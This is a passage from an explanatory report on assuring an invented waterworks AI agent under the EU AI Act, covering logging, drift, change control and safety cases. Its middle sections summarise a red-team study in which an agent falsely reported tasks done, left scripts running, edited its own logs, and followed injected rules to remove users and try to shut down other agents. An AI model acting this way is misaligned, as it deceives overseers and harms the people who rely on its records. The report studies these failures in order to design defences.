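Two draft standards go into more detail. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the European standards bodies, has separate clauses on events that help to analyse hazards, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and events that deployers need for their own monitoring. It relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, which DIN also plans to adopt in Germany. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment.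 Nannini and colleagues point out that even a finished standard gives a provider no presumption of conformity until the EU cites it in its Official Journal.

### Records for reconstructing one action

For the invented agent's request to isolate pump 2, an investigator would need the following records. All the entries are invented.

| Record | Example | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
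| Identity and time | The agent's own credential, task 4417, 9:02 | Whether the agent or a person made the request |
| Model version and settings | The supplier's dated version name, temperature 0 | Whether the supplier had changed the model |
| Instructions | Full text of version 12 | Whether someone had edited them |
| Memory and documents | Each note the scaffold loaded, with the text of any linked document | Whether a stored note misled the model |
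| Tools and permissions | Five tools; isolation allowed for pump 2 only | Whether the agent had more access than it needed |
| Model input and output | The text sent to the model and the request it returned | What the model had in front of it |
| Tool response | "Pump 1 running", measured at 8:58 | Whether the reading was out of date |
| Approval | Supervisor's name, time, reason, and what the screen showed | Whether the supervisor could have noticed the error |
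| Resulting state | Breaker on pump 2 open at 9:07, flow normal | Whether the isolation took place |

The log has to contain the model's output, because running the same input again may produce a different request. Instructions and documents change less often, so the software can store each version once and identify it in every later entry by its hash, a short code calculated from the text. In practice, any edit to the text produces a different code. At an illustrative 20 kilobytes per call, the agent would produce about 22 gigabytes of log data a year, so storage is unlikely to be a problem. Personal data is a bigger concern, because the log will include fitters' names, and the GDPR requires the works to keep no more of this data than it needs.

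Developers often leave approvals out of their records. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough when people and AI share work, because many failures come from confusion over who delegated what and whether anyone exercised oversight. This is a good reason to record approvals, although Article 12 explicitly requires logs to identify the people who check results only for remote biometric systems.

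### Why an agent's report of completion is not enough

The resulting state has to come from the plant's instruments or another system that the agent doesn't control. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) showed why in an exploratory study of six agents, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine with stored memory, a chat account and email, and could run commands and edit its own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail. The paper describes eleven cases in detail, along with five attempts that did not succeed.

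In one case, a researcher emailed an agent called Ash a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its local mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner could still see the email on the mail provider's website, but Ash had lost access to its mailbox.

Another researcher asked Ash to keep updating a file and watch it for changes. Ash started two background scripts and reported "Setup Complete!" The setup was complete, but Ash didn't mention that the scripts had no stopping condition. In a third case, Ash removed a researcher's name from its memory files and said the record was gone, but the name was still in the text of its current session. Shapira and colleagues warn that such reports create a false record of the system's state, which people and other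 software may rely on.

The study was designed to find failures, not to measure how often they occur. Its agents were early prototypes with very broad access, and all three false or incomplete reports came from the same agent. But anyone designing a log needs to know only that such reports can be wrong. If, to use an invented figure, 1% of completion reports at the works were false, that would affect two tasks a day.

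The scaffold should therefore close a task only when an independent source confirms the agent's report. That source could be the breaker's position for an isolation, or the supplier's confirmation for an order. If the agent can run code, the scaffold should also compare the scripts and scheduled jobs running before and after each task, which would have revealed Ash's two scripts.

The agent must not be able to edit the log either. When Ash removed the researcher's name, it also edited its own daily logs. In another case, a researcher pretending to be the owner persuaded an agent to delete the files holding its memory and records of past conversations. The works should send log entries to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent alter old ones.

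### Two tests for a substantial modification

The works can use these records to see what has changed, and must then decide whether the change requires a new assessment. Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change does if it wasn't planned for in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

The Commission's Blue Guide, which explains EU product law in general, has a three-part test for software changes. In Nannini and colleagues' summary, a change creates a new product if all of these are true:

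1. It modifies the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the initial risk assessment did not anticipate.
2. It changes the nature of the hazard or increases the level of risk.
3. Someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. The guide isn't binding, but market surveillance authorities rely on it heavily.

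The two tests can give different results. Suppose an unplanned update breaks the agent's logging but doesn't change its actions. The agent no longer complies with Article 12, so the update is substantial under the Act. The update may not be substantial under the Blue Guide, because the agent is no more dangerous than before. A provider of a high-risk agent should follow the Act's definition, which is binding and specific to AI, and use the Blue Guide to interpret it. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

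### A new model, a new tool and a stored note

In this example, the invented agent is high-risk and its supplier replaces the underlying model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which a vendor of recruitment software switches to a newer model and the software's accuracy changes significantly. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. If it did not, the agent's provider has to test whether the agent still meets the Act's requirements, and needs the results before it can apply either test properly.

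It is also unclear who is responsible for the change. The model supplier made it, but may not know that the agent exists. The better reading is that the agent's provider is responsible, because it offers the agent under its own name and chose a model that someone else can replace.

Next, suppose the works adds a tool that lets the agent start pumps remotely. The agent could then start a pump while a fitter is working on it, which is a new hazard. If the agent is already in use and the original assessment did not plan for this tool, adding it meets both tests, and the works becomes the provider.

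A tool that only reads is harder to judge. If the agent starts reading suppliers' emails, it gains no new power over the plant, but outsiders can now insert instructions into its input. Nannini and colleagues describe a rule of thumb from Spain's data protection authority that an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. If a new tool would complete that combination, the works should reassess the risk, even if the tool changes nothing in the plant.

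A stored note can change an agent's behaviour even if its model and tools stay the same. Suppose the waterworks has a booster pump, pump B, that lifts water to a hilltop district. In spring, while another main supplies the district, a fitter writes that pump B is a spare, and the agent saves this to memory. By July the district depends on pump B, but the agent still treats it as a spare and asks to isolate it during peak demand.

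The note has increased the risk, but nobody has released an update or put a new product into service. The Blue Guide's test was written for separate updates, but an agent's memory can change its behaviour continuously. Nannini and colleagues call this mismatch "the deepest structural tension" in the current rules.

Under the Act, much depends on what the provider assessed. If it tested the agent with memory switched on and documented what the agent may store, a wrong note is a fault within the approved design, and the works can correct it like any other wrong record. If the provider tested the agent only with an empty memory, it never assessed the agent as it now runs. The works can avoid this fault by making the agent read each pump's status from the equipment register every time and limiting memory to a few approved subjects, such as suppliers' delivery times.

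A document linked in a note can also change while the note stays the same. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to save a link to a shared set of rules that the researcher could edit. After the researcher added new rules, Ash removed people from a chat server and tried to make other agents shut down. Copies of Ash's memory would have contained the same link before and after the edits, so the log also needs to include the text of linked documents.

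### Anticipated adaptation, continued learning and emergent drift

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change after release:

- **Anticipated adaptation** includes choosing tools from a documented list, using information from earlier in a session and retrieving documents. It is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it and assessed its risks.
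- **Continued learning** changes the model itself, for example by training it further on users' conversations. It may be a substantial modification if the initial assessment did not cover it.
- **Emergent drift** is a change that nobody planned. An agent may find a new way to combine its tools, or its stored notes may gradually change what it does.

The note about pump B could be anticipated adaptation or emergent drift, depending on whether the provider assessed the agent with memory. Emergent drift can also change an agent's purpose. Schnurr describes a general-purpose assistant whose supplier adds planning and tool use. The assistant might then contribute to high-risk work even though nobody deployed it for that. The Act's rule on changes of purpose doesn't suit this case because it is written for cases where someone decided to change the purpose.

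Nannini and colleagues conclude that nobody can lawfully place a high-risk agent with untraceable drift on the EU market. They argue that a conformity assessment covers a certain range of behaviour, so a provider that can't detect when the agent leaves that range can't show that the agent still meets the Act's requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring. In April they described this as the current legal position, but the high-risk duties for Annex III uses now don't start until December 2027.

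They also set out minimum measures for making drift traceable. The provider keeps dated copies of the tool list, memory and policies, compares the agent's behaviour with its behaviour in the original assessment, and sets thresholds that trigger a reassessment. The provider then follows a written procedure to determine whether a change is substantial.

A provider could reply that it doesn't need to trace the agent's behaviour if software limits what the agent can do. This works well for the invented town's water supply, because the permit system blocks any request that would leave the town without an available service pump, however much the agent has changed. If the provider's assessment assumed the worst request the agent's permissions allow, later changes in its behaviour cannot lead to a worse outcome than the one assessed.

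The reply is weaker when the agent can cause harm within its limits. The rule for service pumps doesn't cover pump B. An agent that can order parts for up to €500 without approval could spend €100,000 a day by placing one needless order in each of its 200 daily tasks. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey of attacks on agents, which found that existing defences don't prevent harmful actions that an agent's permissions allow. The works could add a pressure limit for the hilltop district and a daily spending cap, but only after someone has thought of those hazards.

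Limits on actions hardly help with a recruitment agent. Its only action may be to rank applicants, and any permission that allows a fair ranking also allows one that has begun to favour younger people.

Limits also don't satisfy every legal duty. An agent that drifts into referring every task to staff may be safe, but it no longer does its job with the accuracy its provider declared. Nannini and colleagues therefore have the better argument about the law. Fixed limits still reduce the harm that undetected drift can do, so the works can check less often for drift that the permit system would contain.

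### A worked drift check

The works can track how often the agent refers a task to staff instead of finishing it. Suppose that over several months it has referred an average of 56 of its 1,400 weekly tasks, or 4%. This week it refers 84, or 6% (all figures are invented). If the tasks are independent, the weekly count has a standard deviation of

√(1,400 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 7.3

The increase of 28 is therefore about 3.8 standard deviations. If nothing had changed, a count this high would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 weeks.

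The increase is less striking if the assumptions are wrong. If the figure of 56 came from a single earlier week, it is uncertain too, and the two weeks differ by only about 2.4 standard deviations. Tasks may also be linked. If one faulty sensor typically causes five referrals at once, the weekly count varies much more, and the increase is only about 1.7 standard deviations.

Even a clear increase doesn't show that the agent has become more dangerous. It may have become more cautious after a model update, which could reduce the risk. It may have become worse at understanding notes, in which case it probably also makes more mistakes in the tasks it finishes. Or the work may have changed rather than the agent, perhaps because a new fitter writes unclear notes.

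An engineer can use the stored versions to tell a change in the agent from a change in the work. First, the engineer runs this week's tasks through last quarter's agent. If that version also refers about 6% of them, the work has changed. Then the engineer runs last quarter's tasks through today's agent. If it refers 6% of those, the agent has changed. Both tests need the tool responses from the log, and the first also needs the old model. If the agent makes a call that isn't in the log, the engineer needs a simulation of the plant to supply the response.

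To find out whether the risk has changed, reviewers need to check a sample of the 1,316 tasks that the agent didn't refer. Finding more errors than before would suggest that the agent now does its work less well. Finding fewer would suggest that the extra referrals are useful, although four more a day also leave staff with less time for each one. The risk can also change while the number of referrals stays the same, since the agent might still refer 56 tasks a week but no longer refer the dangerous ones.

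The works also has to limit false alarms. If it tracks 20 independent measures and investigates every change of more than two standard deviations, it will get about one false alarm a week. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations reduces this to about three a year, but the works will then miss smaller changes. Narayanan and Nagaraj found in a simulation that a common way of setting thresholds flagged about 90% of the unchanged agents in their highest-risk group. The problem came from a mismatch in sample sizes and disappeared when they set the thresholds with the same calculation that the monitor used.

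### Pinning, retesting and approving changes in advance

Pinning means using one dated version of a model until the agent's provider decides to change it. This prevents surprise updates and keeps test results valid for longer. But the model's supplier will eventually withdraw the version, and until then the agent misses any improvements. The agent's memory, documents and tools can also still change while the model is pinned.

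The supplier's service can affect the agent too. *Agents of Chaos* reports that an agent's replies on politically sensitive subjects repeatedly stopped with an "unknown error", and attributes this to the model supplier's interface. The works can't inspect a model that runs on a supplier's servers, but it can send the same small set of test tasks every day and investigate any change in the results.

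Retesting after each change provides better evidence about the agent now in use. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose software that checks for new model versions and stores a hash of the agent's instructions with each validation, so that later edits are easy to detect. But a large test is hard to repeat often. If the supplier updated the model every month, a 15-day test of 3,000 tasks would take up half the agent's time unless the works could simulate the tasks.

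A provider can also have a range of changes approved in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and how they could affect safety. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

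The AI Act leaves room for something similar, because a change that the initial assessment planned for is not a substantial modification. But the provider of the invented agent can assess it without an outside body, so nobody independent would necessarily review the plan. As Schnurr points out, providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A plan that only says "we may update the model" would be so broad that it assessed nothing. A useful plan states what may change and which results are acceptable, as in this invented example:

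| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | A newer version of the same supplier's model, with the same tools, permissions and instructions |
| Test | 3,000 simulated tasks, including every past note about unfinished work |
| Acceptable result | No wrong isolation request, and between 3% and 5% of tasks referred to staff |
| Release | One task in ten for the first week, with the old version ready to take over |
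| Everything else | Check whether a new assessment is needed |

A change can follow its approved plan and still cause problems in other systems. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. An update to the first system stays within its approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the risk scores now mean something different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though it hasn't changed. A plan should therefore list every system that uses the agent's output and include those systems in the test.

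The works would do best to keep the model at a fixed version, approve a narrow range of updates in advance, and carry out a new assessment for any tool that can change the plant. If the supplier withdraws the old version before a new one passes, staff should do the agent's work until one does.

### Reporting an incident

Some faults must also be reported to the authorities. If an incident exposes fitters' personal data, the works may have to report it under the GDPR as well as giving the 24-hour warning under NIS2. Nannini and colleagues noted in April that the two laws still had different deadlines, forms and authorities. Once the high-risk duties apply, the provider must also report serious incidents under the AI Act, and it will need the works' logs to do so.

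The works should save a copy of the agent's memory, instructions, permissions and model version before anyone corrects the fault, because a quick repair could destroy the evidence. The first report should rely on the plant's instruments and the protected log instead of the agent's summary. If the cause was the note about pump B, staff can also use the log to find which other tasks loaded it, and check those before another request cuts off the hilltop district.

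## Building and judging the assurance case

The invented waterworks now has access tests, a rule in its permit system, results from planted faults and a log of changes. The assurance case has to explain why the town will keep its water supply, because none of these records does. Someone outside the team must be able to check each step of the explanation.

### The parts of a case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a particular thing, such as "the agent cannot isolate a pump outside its work order". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a record of 200 attempts to isolate such pumps that the permit system refused (an invented figure). The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. In this example,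 the argument is that the permit system applies the same check to every request, so it would refuse other attempts too.

An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving, such as that the agent has no other route to the pumps. A defeater is a reason the claim might be false. It can contradict the claim directly, for example if a log entry shows that the wrong pump was isolated. It can undermine the evidence, for example if the engineer tested last year's permit system. It can also break the link between the evidence and the claim, for example if the permit system skips its check while restarting.

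The author can answer a defeater with more evidence, a change to the system or a narrower claim. An unanswered defeater should stay in the case as a known doubt. "The agent is safe" is a poor claim because nobody can say which observation would defeat it.

### Published patterns and what they leave open

York's SACE guidance, by Hawkins and colleagues, includes ready-made argument patterns. They start with the claim that a system is sufficiently safe throughout its life, then treat operation within its limits and outside them separately. Within the limits, the person writing the case argues that a set of safety requirements deals with every hazardous scenario. Each requirement needs evidence, a breakdown into more detailed requirements, or both. A separate claim covers failures that the design itself introduces. For example, a permit system that handles one request at a time prevents two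 simultaneous isolations, but a stuck request could block an urgent one.

The patterns also show where the author must justify confidence in the material. The hazard list needs its own argument about how it was compiled and reviewed. For tests, the author must show that the system passed, that each requirement had enough tests, that the tests were run properly, and that the test set-up resembled the real one. For a mathematical proof, the author must show that the formula captures the requirement and that the model matches the system.

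Hawkins and colleagues assume that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe", and leave legal and ethical questions to other guidance. Habli and colleagues address some of those questions in the BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded), which places the York patterns in the middle of a larger structure. Above them is an ethics argument about whether the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. At the invented works, the company would save labour while the fitters bore the risk of injury, and whoever writes the assurance case would have to justify that.

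Arguments about the models support the system argument. For a model trained for one purpose, the case's author justifies the training and test data. For a general-purpose model, the author argues for each dangerous capability either that it cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. A waterworks that buys an LLM can do little of this, because the supplier holds the data and most of the test results. Habli and colleagues caution that arguments for general-purpose models are at an early stage and have not had independent scrutiny.

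Lee and colleagues give more help with wording claims about an agent. They separate limits that the design imposes on access, tools or physical control from limits within the model. If the permit system refuses requests for the wrong pump, the limit comes from the design, and an assessor can inspect the mechanism and try to get past it. If the claim relies on the model declining to make such requests, the evidence has to come from adversarial tests of the model, and the next model update could invalidate the results.

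They also provide four patterns, which cover hazards discovered only through testing, comparisons without a correct answer, systems that keep changing, and numerical thresholds. The pattern for changing systems helps with the period after release, which the York guidance doesn't cover. It links each claim to measures that staff monitor, sets limits for those measures, and includes validating the system again after each update. Of the 112 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, no more than a tenth linked claims to monitoring and management decisions during use. Many of the studies also claimed that a system was "no worse" than another without establishing how safe the other one was.

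Staff at the works still have to find the hazards that arise between tasks and decide how often a loss of flow is tolerable.

### A branch for loss of flow

The top claim of this branch is "the agent will not cause loss of flow by isolating pumps". An assessor can't test it until the works defines its terms. In this invented example, "loss of flow" means that no service pump is delivering water when the town needs it, and "will not" means no more than once in 500 years. The claim covers one version of the agent and a plant with two service pumps, and assumes either pump can supply the town alone.

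The dosing interlock can't support this claim. It shuts off the chemicals after the flow has stopped, so it belongs in a branch about contamination. The works therefore adds a changeover interlock, a conventional circuit that prevents staff from opening a pump's breaker until a flow switch shows that the other pump is delivering water.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| **Permissions:** the agent can affect a service pump only by requesting isolation of the one in its work order | Refused attempts to do anything else with the agent's credential; a list of all accounts on its machine | A script on the machine still contains the maintenance team's shared password |
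| **Cross-task rule:** the permit system accepts an isolation only if the other service pump is available | A check of every combination of pump states; tests with simultaneous requests | The equipment register lists a pump as available after its motor has failed |
| **Changeover interlock:** staff cannot isolate a pump until the other one is delivering water | A test before first use; yearly proof tests | Staff leave the emergency bypass switched on |
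| **Reviewer:** supervisors miss fewer than one unsafe request in ten | 29 planted faults, all caught | None of the planted faults involved a failed standby pump |
| **Change control:** nobody changes the agent, the permit system or the pumps without repeating the affected tests | A comparison of the running version with the tested one; records of each change | Demand grows until one pump can't supply the town, and nobody records this as a change |

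The works can answer several of these defeaters cheaply. It can change the shared password, install an alarm that sounds whenever the bypass is on, and compare peak demand each month with the capacity of one pump. It can also run each standby pump weekly, but a pump could still fail an hour after its test, so that doubt remains in the case.

The author must also explain how the subclaims combine. If the permissions or change control fail, the rest of the branch gives little support to the claim. The rule, the reviewer and the interlock back one another up, which Lee and colleagues call a barrier argument. A diagram with five boxes under one claim can hide this difference. An assessor who misses it could accept a single weak barrier as enough, or reject a sound case because one backup is imperfect.

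### Judging the branch

An assessor can begin by tracing each subclaim to the obligation behind it. If the agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act, the permissions help meet the Act's cybersecurity requirement, the reviewer helps meet its oversight requirement, and change control helps meet its rules on substantial modification. The rule and the interlock come from the hazard analysis, which is part of the duty to manage risk. Tracing also shows where an obligation has no subclaim. Article 14 requires a way to stop the agent safely, but the reviewer subclaim covers only the refusal of requests, so the case needs a separate branch for the stop.

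Next, the assessor checks that the evidence applies to the version in use. Suppose the works tested version 12 of the agent's instructions and now runs version 14. The tests of the permissions, the rule and the interlock still count, because none of those safeguards depends on what the agent decides. The results from the planted faults are less reliable, because the new version may make different mistakes that are harder for supervisors to notice. If the works had also updated the permit system, it would have to repeat the tests of the rule.

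The assessor then looks for one assumption that supports several subclaims. Suppose that once a year the agent requests an isolation while the register wrongly lists the other pump as available. Supervisors miss one unsafe request in ten, and the interlock fails one time in 100 (all invented figures). The author multiplies these rates and concludes that the flow will stop once in 1,000 years, well within the target.

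However, the supervisor's screen takes its pump status from the same register. When the register is wrong, the permit system accepts the request and the supervisor doesn't see the error, so only the interlock remains. The flow would then stop once in 100 years, five times the tolerable rate for the works. Showing supervisors a live reading from the standby pump would help, provided the reading doesn't come from the flow switch that controls the interlock, since a fault in that switch could then defeat both the supervisor's check and the interlock.

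Finally, the assessor supposes that all five subclaims are true and looks for a way the top claim could still be false. An agent that has become too cautious might request ten needless isolations a year, each lasting six hours. Every request would name the right pump, and the other pump would be running each time. But the town would depend on a single pump for 60 extra hours a year. If a running pump breaks down once every five years on average, a breakdown during those hours would stop the flow about once every 730 years (again with invented figures).

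That uses up about two thirds of the risk the works can tolerate, and no subclaim covers it. The author could add a subclaim that the permit system limits the hours the town spends on one pump. An author who argues that the breakdown, not the agent, caused the stoppage has to say so in the definition of the top claim so that the works can decide whether to accept it.

### Substitutes for an argument

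A compliance table has a row for each clause of a law or standard. The row for Article 14 might say "supervisor approves isolations" and refer to a written procedure. The table works well as an index, but it can be completed without anyone asking how the town might lose its water. Lee and colleagues describe the reasoning such a table would need, which is that the system follows a framework and that no system following the framework poses an unacceptable risk. The second claim is very strong and needs evidence, which compliance tables rarely include. An assessor can recognise the problem when the rows cite procedures rather than results, no row mentions a hazard, and the same table would fit a different plant if the name were changed.

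Benchmark scores for the underlying model are another poor substitute. Habli and colleagues describe tests of image classifiers in which the most accurate model changed as the researchers added haze to the pictures. A buyer who relied on scores from clear pictures would have chosen the wrong model for hazy conditions. Al-Refai and colleagues compared agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. They found that validation based on benchmarks doesn't match operational requirements in these fields, and that general tests of agents miss failures specific to each one.

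The sign of this mistake is evidence that identifies a model but not the tools, instructions or plant. For instance, before Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released, British and American government institutes tested its biological, cyber and software skills and the strength of its safeguards. Those results could support a claim about misuse of that model, but not one about whether a permit system refuses a second isolation.

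The third substitute is a supplier's assurance, such as a letter stating that the model "has undergone extensive safety testing". Even if the supplier is honest, an assessor who can't see the test conditions, the failures or the version tested can't tell whether the results apply to the works. The supplier may also change the model after writing the letter. It's a bad sign if nobody at the works can say what test result would have made the supplier withhold its assurance.

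The works can ask for access to the test records before it signs the contract, when it has the most bargaining power. If the supplier refuses, the works can run its own tests or restructure the argument so that it doesn't depend on the supplier's claim. The loss-of-flow branch already depends little on that claim, because its main barriers work whichever model the agent uses.

### Confirmation bias

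Critics object that an assurance case's author sets out to show that the system is safe, and so is likely to notice supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence. A well-organised diagram can then persuade readers of the same conclusion.

Lee and colleagues' demonstration of their method shows how easily an assurance case can claim too much. It uses a government pilot that replaced one of two human tender reviewers with GPT-4o. On 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency rate was 2.8% between the AI and a human, and 3.0% between two humans. Lee and colleagues conclude that the process can be "safely adopted".

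The difference is less than half a tender in 200. The top claim covers safety, fairness and reliability, but the reported figures measure consistency, and two reviewers can agree because they share a prejudice. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this task has no correct answers. Even so, someone assigned to defeat the claim would probably have asked for a narrower one.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that a good case makes people look for danger. Habli and colleagues describe software that recommends doses of a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis. The developers had identified sudden dose changes as a hazard, so they measured how often the software recommended them. It recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. After the developers changed the training to penalise such changes, the figure fell to 8%. That is a real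 improvement, but 8% is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and an author keen to finish the assurance case might not dwell on that.

Another reply is that people who approve systems without a written argument are also biased, and nobody can inspect their reasoning. This is persuasive but incomplete, because a written argument protects people only if someone with time and authority inspects it.

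It is uncertain whether safety cases reduce bias or increase it, because there is no robust evidence that they work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface for supervising a web agent and found that it made people more confident in the errors they missed but not meaningfully more accurate. This is an indirect warning for safety cases, since supervising a web agent is a different task from reading an assurance case.

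Lee and colleagues warn that reasoning from a failure to its likely cause is prone to confirmation bias unless people check it in another way. Suppose the invented agent requests the wrong pump about once every three months. The team blames an ambiguous work order, rewrites the form, and sees no wrong request for a month. If such errors occur at random, about 72% of months would pass without one even if the new form made no difference. Replaying the old work orders with the new form would be a better test.

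The works can reduce the bias by giving one engineer the task of defeating the case and treating each defeater found as a success. Before testing, it should also write down which results would make it withdraw a claim. These precautions matter more if a language model drafts the case. Lee and colleagues report that such models can speed up drafting but do not reliably produce accurate text or traceable evidence without human review.

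### Who can assess an agent independently

The EU AI Act lets the provider of the hypothetical agent assess it internally, so a plant that wants an independent opinion has to find someone competent to give one.

The loss-of-flow branch alone calls for several kinds of knowledge. A functional safety engineer can assess the interlock, and a security tester can attack the permissions. Judging the planted faults takes some knowledge of statistics and of how people behave when they review repetitive requests. The branch also requires knowledge of how LLM agents fail and how the plant runs in practice. Few people can do all of this, so the works will probably need a small team. No one on the team should have built the agent or have a fee that depends on approving it, and the team needs the authority to delay the launch.

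The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), sets out Britain's plan to make such people easier to find. It counts over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and values that market at about £1.01 billion in 2024. Independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of it, and the figures don't show how many of the companies could assess an agent that requests pump isolations.

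DSIT consulted assurance firms, industry and regulators, and found serious problems with quality, skills shortages, access to information and the pace of technical change, according to the accountancy body ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*. One of the roadmap's models for improving quality is professional certification or registration of assessors. A register would help buyers check a person's qualifications, but it wouldn't give assessors access to a supplier's test records.

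techUK's *One year on* (2026) lists the four immediate actions the roadmap promised: a consortium to professionalise the market, a skills framework, work on access to information, and an innovation fund. The consortium launched in June 2026. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) explains that BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it with DSIT's support, while techUK, a trade association, leads its industry advisory group. Companies that build and buy AI therefore have a say in the rules for the people who will assess them. Their practical knowledge is useful, but the consortium will have to prevent them from setting a standard that favours their own interests.

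When the consortium launched, it still had to develop its main products, which BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists as a voluntary code of ethics, a skills and competencies framework, and a study of the information assessors need. The government that published the roadmap has since left office, so the remaining work also depends on its successor's support.

Until a recognised qualification exists, the works has to examine its assessors directly. It can ask which agents with real tools they have tested, who on the team understands water treatment, and what they would do if the supplier withheld evidence. It can also ask for an anonymised report in which they advised a client not to deploy a system. The works would learn more from a short paid trial, in which it could give each candidate the loss-of-flow branch with the shared register left in and see who finds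 it.
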